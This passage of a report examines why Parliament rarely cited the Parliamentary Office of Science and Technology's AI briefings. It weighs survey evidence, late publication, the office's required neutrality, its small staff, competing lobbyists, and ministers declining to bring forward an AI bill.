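Only 16 of the 107 chose POST. The figure for MPs represents just five people, and MPs who answer a survey about research are probably more interested in research than most. But regular use is a demanding standard for an office that covers a limited number of topics. A member could find one POSTnote very useful and still not report using POST regularly.

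POST fared better in the interviews. One peer would "always read anything coming from POST", and another interviewee preferred its work to the Library's because all of it was usable. But some members knew very little about the office. One person on the staff of a Lords select committee knew "virtually nothing about POST", which is a bad sign because the office's main job is to support committees.

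Kenny and colleagues also recorded what people used research for. The counts cover research of all kinds, not just POST's:

- 25 people used it for scrutiny or to inform policy
- 16 wanted background knowledge
- 11 used it to form an opinion
- 10 used it to support a view, usually one they already held
- 3 used it to score political points

People could give more than one purpose, and "scrutiny" covers everything from questioning a witness to amending a bill, so these numbers don't show how often research changed a decision. They do suggest that counting changed decisions would miss much of what research is used for.

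A later study helps to explain why committee footnotes so rarely cite POST. Marc Geddes, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed 26 MPs and 24 officials for *Good Evidence* (2023) during a year-long fellowship that POST helped to organise. He had invited 95 MPs, and warns that those who accepted probably take committee work more seriously than the rest.

Nearly all the interviewees took "evidence" to mean what people formally submit to a committee or tell it at a hearing. MPs mostly skimmed the written submissions, if they read them at all, and relied on briefing papers from committee staff. Officials drafting reports usually favoured oral evidence, because members had heard it themselves, and looked through it for usable quotes. A POSTnote is at a disadvantage because nobody has submitted it to the inquiry and members haven't questioned its author.

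Research by Parliament's own staff matters more at the start of an inquiry. Officials told Geddes that it was often the starting point for deciding the scope and terms of reference. Any influence POST had at that stage would hardly show in the final report. For the Commons inquiry, though, that influence could only have come from informal advice or POST's 2020 and 2021 briefings.

At least one newer study exists, *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (Maisuria, 2025). The House of Commons Library and POST hosted it together, but it covers how Parliament's researchers use academic work rather than how members use POST.

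### How many people read POST's briefings?

The best usage figures come from EPTA's October 2012 profile of POST. About 220 MPs, a third of the House of Commons, and 170 peers had signed up to receive every POSTnote. In a 2009 survey of 50 parliamentarians, more than 80% had used POSTnotes more than once in the past year. POSTnotes also accounted for around a third of all downloads from Parliament's website, though many of those readers were presumably students and other members of the public.

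These figures are compatible with those from the 2017 survey, though they look much better, because using a POSTnote twice in a year is a far less demanding measure than naming POST as a regular source.

Neither set of figures covers the AI briefings. POST's archive of annual reports and evaluations, *Reports and documents*, has no annual report after 2015/16 and nothing after 2019. So it contains no download figures for the 2023 explainer and no attendance figures for any event on AI since then. Bennett stresses POST's impact on committee scrutiny and describes growing demand for its research, but he heads the office, so his account is not independent.

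Parliament publishes such numbers for the Commons Library. *Bridging research and policy* (Hill-Cawthorne, 2024), a set of slides by the Commons Librarian, reports 17,000 research requests and 220 debate packs, which are collections of material for members who plan to speak, in 2023/24. The slides list POST as one of 11 places where MPs get information but give no equivalent figures for it. According to EPTA, debate packs often included POSTnotes in 2012. If they still do, members may be reading POST's work in these packs and thinking it is the Library's.

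### What held POST back?

Late publication best explains POST's absence from the committee reports. POST published its explainer almost 14 months after the Commons inquiry opened. Interviewees told Kenny and colleagues that research had the most effect early in an inquiry. One member of Lords committee staff said that research shapes the questions staff draft, members put those questions to several witnesses, and the committee then has many answers that it wants to reflect in its report. Once written submissions had arrived, further research seldom made much difference.

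Late publication doesn't fully explain POST's limited influence. ChatGPT was released to the public a month after the inquiry opened, so no office could have had a briefing on it ready in time. Committees can also ask POST for advice without waiting for a publication. But the 2020 POSTnote was available from the first day, and the committee didn't cite that either. Late publication also doesn't explain the debates of November 2024 and December 2025.

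#### The speed of AI

AI also develops faster than POST publishes briefings on it. The explainer came out 13 months after ChatGPT. Even if it took six months to write, that is less than half the gap, so POST must have started late or had other work to finish first. POST does not normally update a briefing after publication, while the Commons Library made about 1,000 updates to its topical briefings in 2023/24.

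Some of the material ages slowly, however. The difference between supervised and unsupervised learning hasn't changed since 2023, and members could still use POST's account of it. POST has also begun to offer quicker formats. It produces Rapid Evidence Assessments with university researchers, based on searches of academic databases, and Bennett discusses using AI tools to speed up POST's work. Both may help with future inquiries, but slowness was probably not the main obstacle in debates, because speakers didn't cite the slow-ageing material either.

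#### The rule against recommendations

POST is unlikely to change a decision directly because it has to stay neutral. Committees have to recommend something, and Geddes found that MPs and officials valued witnesses who brought clear messages and solutions. One experienced MP thought committee briefings emphasised political balance too much, at the expense of analysis. In the 2017 study, the nine people who used research to provide balance were all staff rather than MPs or peers.

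One argument for POST's neutrality is that it lets members of every party use POST. In the 2009 survey an MP praised POSTnotes as impartial, clear and "just the right length". Committee staff told Kenny and colleagues that they sometimes paid for outside research because a topic was highly political and they wanted independent work. POST's Board includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, and it would be hard to keep the support of all of them if the office campaigned for an AI bill.

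Neutrality may well stop POST from supplying recommendations, but it doesn't explain why so few members name POST as a source. The Commons Library also has to be impartial, yet 78% of MPs in the survey used it regularly. One MP said that the whole House accepted a Library note as "beyond dispute".

#### A small staff

POST had eight advisers at the time of the 2017 study, two of them on outside funding, and has eight research staff now. There is no sign that it grew to deal with AI, and Gajjar also had to cover the physical sciences. POST chooses topics partly by how much time its authors have, so a small staff may be part of the reason it never wrote a briefing on the AI Safety Institute.

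Fellows partly make up for POST's shortage of staff. With more staff, POST would probably have published briefings earlier and on more subjects. It's less clear that members and committees would have used them more, since they rarely cited the briefings that already existed.

#### Competition

POST also competes with organisations that work faster and want something from members. One MP told Kenny and colleagues that the Trades Union Congress sent a summary of its concerns within about 48 hours of a bill being announced. Of 18 MPs who answered a question about how research reached them, 11 said it mostly arrived without their asking. One Commons Library staff member mainly used think tanks rather than academic research, because think tanks wrote about the immediate political issue.

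MPs' lack of time makes the competition harder. None of the 11 MPs who answered the relevant question said they had enough time to find and use research. A member with ten minutes before an AI debate is likely to use whatever is already in their inbox, as several speakers may have done with PauseAI's briefing in December 2025.

An impartial office should be most useful when everyone else is lobbying. An MP on one select committee said of some witnesses, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?", and only six of 11 MPs in the survey felt very or quite confident about judging the quality of research. This is good reason to think members need something like POST, but it doesn't show that they used it on AI. In the debates, competition from other briefings seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lateness, because speakers had POST's briefings available and used other people's.

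#### When ministers say no

Even if a POST briefing had shaped a recommendation, the Government could have rejected it. In its August 2023 interim report, the Commons committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament. Ministers declined in their response that November and kept to the white paper's approach.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had also asked for an analysis of gaps in regulators' powers and welcomed, in its final report, the Government's confirmation that it would carry one out. The committee's position on legislation had softened by May 2024, when it wanted the next Government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved insufficient.

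Labour won the general election that July, so a different government answered the final report. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's response on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Baroness Ritchie was still asking about legislation a year later.
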